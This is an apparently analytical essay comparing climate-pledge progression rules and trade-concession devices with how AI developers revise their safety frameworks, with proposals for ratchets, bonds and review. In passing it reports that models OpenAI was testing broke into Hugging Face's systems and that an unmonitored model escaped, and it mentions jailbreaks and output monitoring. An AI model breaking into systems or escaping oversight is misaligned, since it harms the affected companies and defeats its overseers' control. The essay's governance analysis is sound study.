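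Adding conditions to a climate pledge can hide a reduction in the firm part, which the government promises to deliver itself. A country that pledged a firm 20% cut in emissions might replace it with a 30% cut, half of which depends on foreign money. The total has risen, but the firm part has fallen to 15%. Reviewers should therefore compare the firm part of each pledge with the firm part of the previous one. A poor country may still have good reason to ask for help, and a conditional target can show donors what their money would achieve.

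A limit in tonnes, with fixed rules for counting forests, would prevent most of these changes, but it would not stop a government from setting a weak first target. Some countries have voluntarily moved towards such a limit. Nigeria used to measure its pledge against a forecast of rising emissions, but it has now promised to cut emissions by 32.2% from their 2018 level by 2035, according to the IEA. Its government could still revise the 2018 estimate, as Brazil did with its estimate for 2005.

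### Whether the progression rule raised any pledge

The rule applied to nearly every country at once, so researchers have no similar countries without it for comparison. Several other changes between 2015 and 2021 could also have led governments to promise more.

Cheaper clean technology could also explain stronger pledges. According to UNEP's summary of its 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power have continuously outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts. When clean power becomes cheaper than a government expected, the government can promise larger cuts at no extra cost, and so appear to follow the progression rule even if the rule had no influence on its pledge. But clean energy kept getting cheaper after 2021 while pledges as a whole barely improved, so technology cannot be the full explanation either.

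The largest changes to pledges often followed elections. The United States roughly doubled its target in 2021, three months after President Biden took office, and abandoned it under President Trump. Australia repeated its 2015 target in 2020, then raised it from 26–28% to 43% in 2022, within weeks of a change of government. Brazil restored its original limit after President Lula replaced President Bolsonaro. The progression rule was the same before and after each of these elections, so it can't by itself explain why the pledges changed.

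A government can also escape the rule altogether by leaving the agreement, as the United States did.

Peer pressure may have led some countries to raise their pledges. Japan announced an increase in its target from 26% to 46% at a summit that Biden held for other leaders in April 2021. The effect of peer pressure is difficult to separate from that of the Paris Agreement, because the agreement's five-year cycle gave leaders a reason to compare their pledges that year.

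An experiment by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg isolated the effect of review. In their 2016 article, *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*, volunteers played a game in which they could each contribute money to prevent a shared loss, and some groups could also review one another's behaviour. The review affected what people said they would contribute more than what they actually contributed. A game played for small sums is a poor model of how a government behaves, but the result is a reason not to treat a higher pledge as proof of larger cuts.

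Negotiators at Antalya applied little pressure to countries that were late with their pledges. On 16 November the COP 31 Presidency urged them in a draft to submit pledges "demonstrating progression and highest possible ambition". Three days later the corresponding paragraph contained only a request to submit as soon as possible.

Defenders of the Paris Agreement claim it has had a broader influence. In *Paris+10 diagnosis* (2025), Torres Gunfaus, Deprez and Kauffmann argue that it was never meant to transform economies on its own. They credit it with giving governments, companies and campaigners a common direction and making leaders politically answerable at home, but find that implementation lags behind the pledges. Their institute, IDDRI, advised the French government before the Paris conference and helped promote the cycle of rising pledges, so it is partly assessing its own work. Their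 argument is plausible, but it concerns the agreement as a whole. Nearly universal participation or a shared temperature goal could have had the same effects without a progression rule.

There is better evidence that the process changed how governments prepare their pledges. In *How Countries Strengthened Their NDCs in the 2025 Cycle*, the NDC Partnership, which helps countries prepare pledges, reviewed 54 from the latest round. It found the strongest improvements in procedures, such as wider public consultation.

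The pledges also add little to what governments are already doing. UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming on current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges. Climate Action Tracker's figures are 2.7°C and 2.6°C. The gap would probably be wider if the rule had pushed many large emitters to promise far more than they would have done anyway. The rule may still have influenced a few countries without changing these totals much.

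The strongest sign that governments pay attention to progression comes from Brazil and Mexico, which tried to avoid its consequences. In 2020, instead of announcing a lower percentage, each kept its old figure and changed the baseline it was measured against. This suggests that they expected an openly lower number to be embarrassing, though the embarrassment might have come from voters or journalists who knew nothing about Article 4.3. It kept both governments from lowering the percentage, but not from loosening the limit on emissions.

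## How AI safety frameworks are changed now

An AI developer that revises its safety framework mostly follows a procedure it wrote itself. Brazil and Mexico, by contrast, had to submit their revised climate pledges to a UN body, under a treaty that expected each pledge to exceed the last. Lawmakers have begun to impose duties on AI developers, but these mainly concern how a company announces a change and, to a much lesser extent, what it may change.

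### Who approves a change

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Developer | Who approves a change | Notice to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, after consulting a trust | The new text and a list of changes, by the day it takes effect |
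| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group. The board can overrule them | No set period |
| Google DeepMind | No separate procedure for amendments | No set period |

None of these companies needs an outsider's consent to change its framework. Anthropic comes closest, because its board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes, though the trust can't veto them. The trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

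Anthropic has also loosened the amendment clause. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to publish a new text before any change took effect. Since February 2026 it may publish the text on the day the change takes effect. The clause requires the company to record what changed but not why, although Anthropic has usually given reasons.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The new version no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the standard was meant to stop large numbers of people from getting an unguarded model that could help them make weapons, and that people were more likely to get one through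 a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic weakened the standard just before it had to meet it for the first time, later that month.

### When a rival's conduct permits weaker safeguards

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk does not increase. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

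Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. OpenAI could argue that attackers will use the rival's model, so lowering its figure to 80% would add little risk. A third company with the same clause could then choose 70%. The condition stops each company from dropping to the worst developer's level, but lets all of them move towards it.

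In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did.

These clauses are a little like the right to withdraw equivalent concessions under Article XXVIII of GATT, since in both cases one party may do less because another has done less. But a country that withdraws a tariff concession hurts exporters in the country that weakened its promise first. A developer that lowers its safeguards saves money and exposes the public to more risk, while the careless rival loses nothing. The clause therefore gives developers no reason to keep safeguards high.

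Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had a similar clause in a footnote. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

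### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. By version 2.2, the policy paired each capability threshold with a standard of protection. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons required the ASL-3 standard. A model that could substantially help a state weapons programme would probably require ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined.

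The company also agreed to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless its tests showed that the model was safely below it.

Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, could approve temporary measures if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before Anthropic had them ready. These measures had to give the same assurance. If no such measures would work, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the weakness was in security, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

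### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separated what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved the stricter safeguards to the industry list, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

Anthropic still has two commitments to delay. Both depend on competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

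| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Pause | Delay, but only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are as good |
| One competitor has such a model and weak safeguards | Pause, or openly lower the required safeguards | No duty to delay |
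| Anthropic can't tell what its competitors have | Pause | Anthropic uses its best judgement |

Anthropic also changed its plans for models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons. It had expected these models to need ASL-4, but now plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. Security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers became a recommendation to the industry. The commitments to delay cover models at this capability threshold only if they are also "highly capable".

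For the less advanced weapons threshold, Anthropic made a promise that resembles a non-regression clause. The details of its ASL-3 protections may change, but the company says it will "maintain equally or more robust measures over time". Its board could still remove that promise.

**Roadmaps.** Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but the company publicly grades its progress and says it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. This resembles the Paris Agreement's expectation that each country's new pledge will go further than its last, except that Anthropic assesses its own pledges.

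Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of old goals, gives an example. In February the company set a goal for 1 January 2027 of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. It compared an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September, declared the goal complete on 6 October, and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. The archive preserves the original wording, so an outsider can check whether Anthropic moved the target. But a ratchet would oblige the company to keep performing at that level, and removing a completed goal does not.

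Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report in which it assesses the dangers its models pose and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. Anthropic must also state where its safeguards have changed since the previous report and how the changes affected overall risk. Readers can therefore learn that protection has weakened even when the policy has stayed the same.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals make the world dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. This is the strongest new check in the policy, because it lets the trust veto decisions that rely on the argument companies are most tempted to use. But the trust cannot veto an amendment that removes this power.

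**Outside review.** Anthropic must send a report to at least one independent expert if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Even a very critical review would not stop a release. When the policy took effect, none of Anthropic's models required a review, though the company was running trials.

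### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it had found it hard to tell when a model crosses a threshold. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had done less than it hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve the later safeguards. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

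Anthropic openly withdrew a promise it no longer expected to keep. It said it could instead have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but that this would have defeated the purpose. The point deserves some credit, since Brazil was less open when it kept its 43% target but changed the baseline it was measured from.

The main argument in the policy itself is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

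Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new version, defended it in a personal essay. He conceded that many people had understood the old policy as a binding promise to pause, alone if necessary, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might lower its safeguards if rivals did not adopt similar ones. He also thought some old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work.

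Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answered that the greatest harm was the damage to trust. People had relied on the earlier commitments, and when a company withdraws one before having to sacrifice anything to keep it, they have less reason to rely on the next.

Karnofsky is right about the old text, but his point also weakens the case for changing it, because the footnote in version 2.2 already let Anthropic avoid pausing alone when a rival was reckless. To use the footnote, the company had to lower its safeguards openly, admit how dangerous AI had become and lobby for regulation. Version 3.0 requires no pause unless one of the two conditions applies, so the burden of proof has moved from Anthropic to its critics, who now have to show that it should delay.

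The change matters most when Anthropic does not know how well its rivals protect their models. This is probably the usual situation, because companies keep many details of their security secret. Competition is a persuasive reason to go ahead when a rival is known to be careless, but a much weaker one when the rival's security is unknown, and version 3.0 leaves that case to Anthropic's judgement.

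### A pause that the policy did not require

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, until January, and will wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for research on future ones. The company said the delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

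The commitments about competitors didn't clearly require this pause. In April, version 3.1 had added only that Anthropic might consider pausing in other circumstances. The episode supports the company's claim that dropping a requirement to pause doesn't mean it will never pause. It also resembles a government charging a tariff well below its ceiling, because Anthropic could resume releases without amending its policy. The company had listed its shares on the stock market eleven days earlier, so it now has public investors who may object to long delays.

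In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the new measures as voluntary first steps that "we hope to formalize over time". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and he considers even the industry's best practices far from adequate.

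### Small amendments and moving thresholds

Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times between April and July 2026. Some of the changes clearly tightened it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires the company to disclose, at least in general terms, whenever it removes something from a public report.

Version 3.4 also loosened the rule that all Anthropic staff with ordinary clearance were to see the full risk reports. Anthropic must now show the full version to at least 200 employees, and the rest see one with minimal omissions. The company explained that it was growing and that some information was too sensitive to share so widely.

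Changes to the thresholds are harder to classify. Version 3.0 set its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons at models that could significantly help expert teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which covers more weapons. But the model must now be able to take the place of a world-leading specialist, which seems to be a higher bar than significant help.

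The threshold for automated AI research changed in a way similar to Brazil's baseline. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could fit two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate into one. Version 3.4 requires progress at double both the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI and the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect. The fastest stretch of a period is at least as fast as its average, so the new test is likely to be harder to meet. Anthropic had earlier estimated that effective computing power, a measure that combines more computing with better methods, grew about 35-fold a year on average in 2018–2024. Fitting two years of that growth into one would mean an increase of about 1,200-fold in a year. If the fastest sustained rate were 50-fold a year, doubling the pace would mean an increase of 2,500-fold.

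On the other hand, version 3.4 added a second way to cross the threshold. A model also counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, whether or not progress has accelerated. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define. The company may well be correcting a poor definition, but it is also deciding when its own strictest rules apply, and it doesn't need any outsider's agreement to do so.

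### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved

OpenAI replaced its first framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) described the new version as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements for reducing risk. The focus was sharper partly because the framework covered less. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A company that drops a risk from its framework may still address it through other policies, but the framework's thresholds and safeguards no longer apply to that risk.

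OpenAI's next revision followed an accident in the summer of 2026, when models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that around the same time, the company found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework.

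One of the new safeguards monitors a model's output in real time. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for a training run, that OpenAI now requires it for its most capable runs, and that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

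These measures are expensive, and they show that companies sometimes tighten their rules after something goes wrong. They also expose a gap in the April 2025 text, in which OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model with a Critical capability until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. OpenAI would decide later what those safeguards were, so the strength of the promise depended on what the company would accept when a valuable model was nearly ready.

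### What California and New York require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required some AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. The duty covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

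The law does not say what counts as a good justification, and no official has to approve the change. A company could justify a change by writing that its old safeguards were too expensive. Anthropic's own timing rule is stricter than the law, since Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

A developer that violates its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's attorney general can seek it. Suppose a company has promised to test a model for three months, but would earn an extra $200 million by releasing it after one month. If the company breaks the promise, the penalty for a single violation is at most half a percent of that gain. If it first shortens the promised period to one month, and publishes the new text and an explanation in time, it owes no penalty.

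SB 53 makes it easier to see when a developer weakens its framework. Journalists, employees and customers can compare the old and new versions and read the company's explanation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a developer that loosened its framework for commercial reasons would take a legal risk if it denied it.

A company can also decide which of its promises the law covers. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. It would have to justify changes to the compliance document to the state, but not necessarily changes to the more ambitious policy. A developer worried about being held to its firmest promises could leave them out of the document that the state enforces.

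New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill, passed in June 2025, would have banned any developer, whatever its framework said, from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped this ban from the final law and largely followed California's approach of requiring companies to publish and explain. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for the largest developers.

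### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act goes further by obliging the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale accidents or help with weapons. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the act's requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

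A signatory that changes its framework must record how and why, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. It also promises to keep the framework at least "state of the art" and to go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that violate the act up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

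Neither American law forbids a developer to weaken its framework or requires it to give anything up in return. The EU does not forbid it either, but a signatory that weakened its safeguards too far would no longer meet the code, and the Commission could treat that as a violation of the act. The code requires the new framework to be good enough, but not to be as strong as the old one, so a company with unusually strong safeguards could lower them to its competitors' level and still comply.

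The EU's minimum also depends partly on what the industry does. If one developer drops a safeguard that all the others keep, the AI Office can cite the others' practice as evidence that the state of the art is higher. It loses that evidence if all the leading developers drop the safeguard within a few months of one another.

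## Whether these devices could bind AI developers

The European code allows a developer that signs it to lower unusually strong safeguards to its competitors' level, and California requires only a published explanation for such a change. Some American proposals would go further, but they mostly test whether a framework is good enough, so a developer could still replace its framework with a weaker one that passes.

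### Proposals so far

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a federal law that includes a ratchet. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by ARI, claims that all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety commitments or found ways around them. The proposed law, outlined in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would cover a handful of companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. A regulator would set minimum standards for these companies' safety frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle, but could never go below a level it had already set. It could relax a technical requirement if safety research had advanced, as long as the public's margin of safety did not shrink. The law would list five areas of risk, including cyberattacks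 and loss of control over AI systems. The regulator could add to that list but not summarily shorten it.

This ratchet keeps the minimum from falling, but it protects each developer's own promises only up to that minimum. Suppose the regulator requires filters that block 90% of requests for help with biological weapons, and one company blocks 99%. The company could drop to 90% without violating anything. The regulator might prevent this by raising the minimum to 99% in the next cycle, since ARI wants one developer's stronger measures to inform later standards. But then the company has a reason to keep its best results to itself. Soviet factory managers similarly held back output because planners raised the target after a good year.

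The draft federal Great American AI Act relies more on private reviewers. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would require large developers to hire government-licensed "independent verification organizations" to assess whether their frameworks were adequate. ARI would let private reviewers check whether a developer follows its framework, but would have only the government judge whether the framework is adequate. That division makes sense, because a reviewer that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to approve the developer's framework.

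*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists a 2023 scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett called "coordinated pausing". If one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer and the others would all pause related work.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips that enforce rules on how their owners may use them. Under one option, a ratchet would allow the rules only to become more permissive, so that whoever controlled them could not later abuse that power. For example, governments might ban all large computing jobs after a serious incident and then gradually add exceptions. With a safety framework, the developer sets its own rules and the concern is that it will loosen them, so a ratchet that only tightens fits better.

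### Whom a developer would have to compensate

Nobody has tried to apply Article XXVIII of GATT to safety frameworks, so any lessons for them are extrapolations. The article works because the countries that lose from a higher tariff are easy to identify, can estimate their lost sales and have concessions of their own to withdraw. A weaker safety framework mainly endangers the public, which has no concessions to withdraw in response.

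In the bicycle example, a higher duty in a crisis was worth 100 to the importing government and cost exporting countries 60, for a joint gain of 40. If people outside the bargain lost 70, the same change would produce a net loss of 30. Similarly, a developer under commercial pressure might gain 100 by dropping a safeguard and releasing a model early, while a rival loses customers worth 60 and the public loses 70 from the extra risk.

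| What happens | Developer | Rival | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer weakens its safeguards and pays nothing | +100 | −60 | −70 | −30 |
| It pays its rival 60 | +40 | 0 | −70 | −30 |
| The rival weakens its own safeguards in response | +100 | 0 | −140 | −40 |
| The developer would have to pay 130, so it keeps the safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paying the rival makes up for its loss but leaves the public exposed. In the third row, the rival saves 60 by cutting its own safeguards, the equivalent of a trading partner withdrawing concessions. This doubles the public's loss, and the threat of it doesn't deter the first developer, which keeps everything it gained. If the rival also won back some customers, the first developer would lose part of its gain and might be deterred, but if it went ahead anyway, the public would still bear both risks.

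Other companies could realistically treat Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. Williams and Freund raise this worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Many of these companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

In the example, a price works only if it covers the full loss of 130. Companies don't normally owe their competitors anything for taking their customers, but the price still has to include the rival's 60, because that part of the developer's gain is only money moved from its rival. The payment could go to the public, but a government agency would have to claim it, since millions of people can't negotiate with a developer.

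### How a developer could pay

The public's loss is much harder to value in dollars than lost poultry sales. Suppose weaker filters raise the yearly chance of an attack that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 million a year if the chance rises by one in 100,000, and $1 billion a year if it rises by one in 1,000. These estimates differ by a factor of 100, while in the poultry dispute the American claim was less than two and a half times the European one. The evidence may not show which estimate is closer, since even Anthropic's long laboratory trial was inconclusive.

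A bond would avoid the need to value each change separately. American coal companies must post one before they start a surface mine, and they lose it if they don't restore the land. An AI developer could deposit $300 million with an independent trustee and lose the money if it weakened certain safeguards. That would be enough to deter the developer from dropping a three-month test if releasing early were worth $200 million, but not if it were worth $1 billion.

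A company would also have to forfeit the bond if it violated its framework. Otherwise, a company that would lose $300 million for openly rewriting its framework would do better to keep the text and violate it, because the penalties under California's SB 53 are so small.

If forfeited bonds went to a developer's rivals, the rivals would have a reason to complain about harmless edits. Paying the money into a fund for independent testing would be safer. The same bond would burden a small company more than it would burden Google, so the amount would need to rise with revenue.

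Even a well-designed bond cannot undo a catastrophe, and a company might regard forfeiting it as paying for permission to take the risk, a limit that Calabresi and Melamed would recognise. Bonds therefore suit promises such as meeting publishing deadlines better than promises to maintain safeguards meant to keep users from obtaining biological weapons.

A developer could compensate for weakening one of those safeguards by adding another. ARI's exception for technical changes works roughly this way, because the regulator checks whether the public is as safe as before. Suppose a company wants to stop scanning every conversation for dangerous requests and check its customers' identities instead. Independent testers could attack both systems. If they got dangerous help in 5% of attempts under the old system and 4% under the new one, the regulator could accept the exchange without assigning a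 monetary value to human life.

When a developer weakens a safeguard, the replacement should guard against the same danger. Stronger protection against cyberattacks would not help people endangered by a weaker biological filter, just as a lower duty on shoes does not help bicycle makers. Testers also have nothing to compare when a developer drops a promise about its future actions, such as a promise to pause.

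### Deciding whether a framework is weaker

A ban on weakening avoids the problem of setting compensation, but somebody has to decide whether a new text is weaker than the old one. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tried to do this commitment by commitment for twelve revisions by seven developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. The 230 include 54 changes that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others, which Zhu's rules counted as weakened. Excluding these from both totals lowers the share to 70%.

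Language models did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed disputed and doubtful cases. Three further runs by the same model agreed closely on whether each commitment had become stronger or weaker, scoring about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This suggests that reviewers with clear rules could sort most individual changes consistently, but it doesn't show that they would sort them correctly, since no other person coded the changes independently. The models were also versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, whose own policy was among the documents.

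Judging the combined effect of the changes is harder. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, Zhu counted 56 existing commitments that the company had weakened, removed or moved, 4 it had strengthened and 26 new ones. A ban that protected each commitment separately would block all 56 changes unless an exception applied. A ban on lowering the overall level would require a reviewer to decide whether the 26 additions made up for those changes. Counting commitments would not settle this, because a promise to pause training and a promise to hold a yearly meeting would each count as one.

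A lawmaker could combine the two approaches by letting developers rearrange most of a framework, provided its overall level of commitment did not fall, and protecting a short list of core commitments separately. The list might include the capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards, the defences against misuse and theft, and the conditions for halting development. A company could then reorganise its committees without a long argument, but could not make up for weaker filters by adding a new committee.

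The reviewer would also need a reliable copy of the old text. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a changed file under the same version number. Zhu found two significant differences, one of which removed models that merely matched the most advanced ones from the framework's scope. A public register of every version, with the date it took effect, would solve this with little effort.

### Removing a mistaken safeguard

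Some safeguards should be removed. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In 2024 the company reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late because its staff were improving how they drew out the model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

A ratchet without exceptions would have forbidden that change, even though two careful tests a year may reveal more than four hurried ones. Under an exception for proven mistakes, Anthropic could have shown a reviewer what the extra three days had added. The reviewer might have allowed six months between tests if the company also tested any model much more powerful than the last one.

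Security is a harder case. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that stealing a model's weights would take a long time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his essay defending Anthropic's revision, Holden Karnofsky calls these limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on them led the company to neglect routine security. He may be right, but an outsider could not easily check, because the evidence is inside the company, much as the evidence about labour costs in Guatemala was in the employers' files. The developer should therefore have to prove that an exception applies, and open its records to do so.

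The exceptions in the US Clean Water Act would need some adaptation for AI developers. Regulators may not cite their own revised rules as new information, and a developer likewise should not be able to cite a threshold it has just redefined. An exception for events outside the company's control would also have to be defined carefully, since almost every developer could say that competition forced it to act.

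Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens while the reviewer considers a request. ARI would halt further development or deployment during a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, which gives the developer a strong reason to settle quickly. A milder rule would keep the old safeguard in force for, say, 60 days. The company could suspend the safeguard immediately if it caused danger, for example if a monitoring system was leaking private data, but would have to notify the reviewer the same day.

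### Progression with published reasons

Under a lighter rule, each new framework should go beyond the last, and the developer would have to give reasons if the new framework did not. California and the EU already require explanations. Zhu's results suggest that readers learn too little from explanations alone.

Eight of the revisions came with some account of what had changed. These accounts clearly identified 140 of 392 significant changes, or 36%. They mentioned another 134 only vaguely, for instance by naming a type of commitment without saying whether it had become weaker, and left out the remaining 118. They clearly identified 30% of weakened commitments and 48% of strengthened ones, but the gap almost disappears if vague mentions are included, at 67% and 70%. Developers seem to describe weakened commitments vaguely more often than they leave them out. These percentages are rough, because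 the models' codings of the changes differed more on disclosure than on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for example, concerned AI that made progress in the field "substantially" faster, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. In September 2025 the company removed the figure and referred only to historical rates, in an update that its announcement said had "sharpened" its definitions.

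Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the text would be a good start but not enough. Anthropic's marked-up copy for version 3.1 showed all five significant changes, but the company did not say in any of its documents whether two of them strengthened or weakened the commitment.

A complete list of changes still would not prevent weakening. Meta openly disclosed in its change log for 2026 that its response to a "high" risk had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft used to review its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. It said it was aligning its schedule with its regulatory obligations, so a legal minimum gave it a reason to review the framework less often.

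Whether a progression rule has any force therefore depends on who may judge the reasons for a revision. The Paris Agreement gives nobody that power. The EU's AI Office can at least ask whether a developer's safeguards are still adequate. Lawmakers could also let it publish a finding that a revision weakens the developer's commitments and that the reasons given do not justify it. The developer could still go ahead, but its customers, employees and investors would have an independent opinion to compare with the developer's.

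Such a finding would apply only to the published text. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer might strengthen its practice while simplifying what it publishes, or do the reverse. They write that outsiders have difficulty telling adaptation from weakening without change logs and reasons for the changes. A reviewer with access to the company could compare the document with the company's practice.

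### Anthropic's pause commitment under each rule

Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 is a good test of whether these devices could bind AI developers. Williams and Freund note that the company lowered none of the safeguards it was using at the time. It acted like a government that raises its tariff ceiling without changing the duty it charges.

The reviewer would first have to establish what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky regards the old promise as conditional, but a commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay argued that it read as unconditional and that the change was therefore massive. Williams and Freund agree with Karnofsky, but think the default has changed. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals had weaker ones, whereas it now starts with a lower level and will add stronger safeguards if rivals do or if it has a clear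 lead.

The commitment had also changed once before. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it could build more powerful models faster than it could meet its own safety requirements. In the 2024 version, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", though it kept a duty to pause training in some circumstances. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. A rule that took effect in 2025 would have protected only the weaker 2024 version.

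| Rule | What Anthropic would have had to do | Could it have removed the commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Offer a public agency something of similar value, or forfeit a bond | Yes, at a price |
| Ban with exceptions | Prove that a listed exception applied | Probably not in February 2026 |
| Progression with reasons | List every change and defend the new version to a reviewer | Yes, possibly against the reviewer's published opinion |

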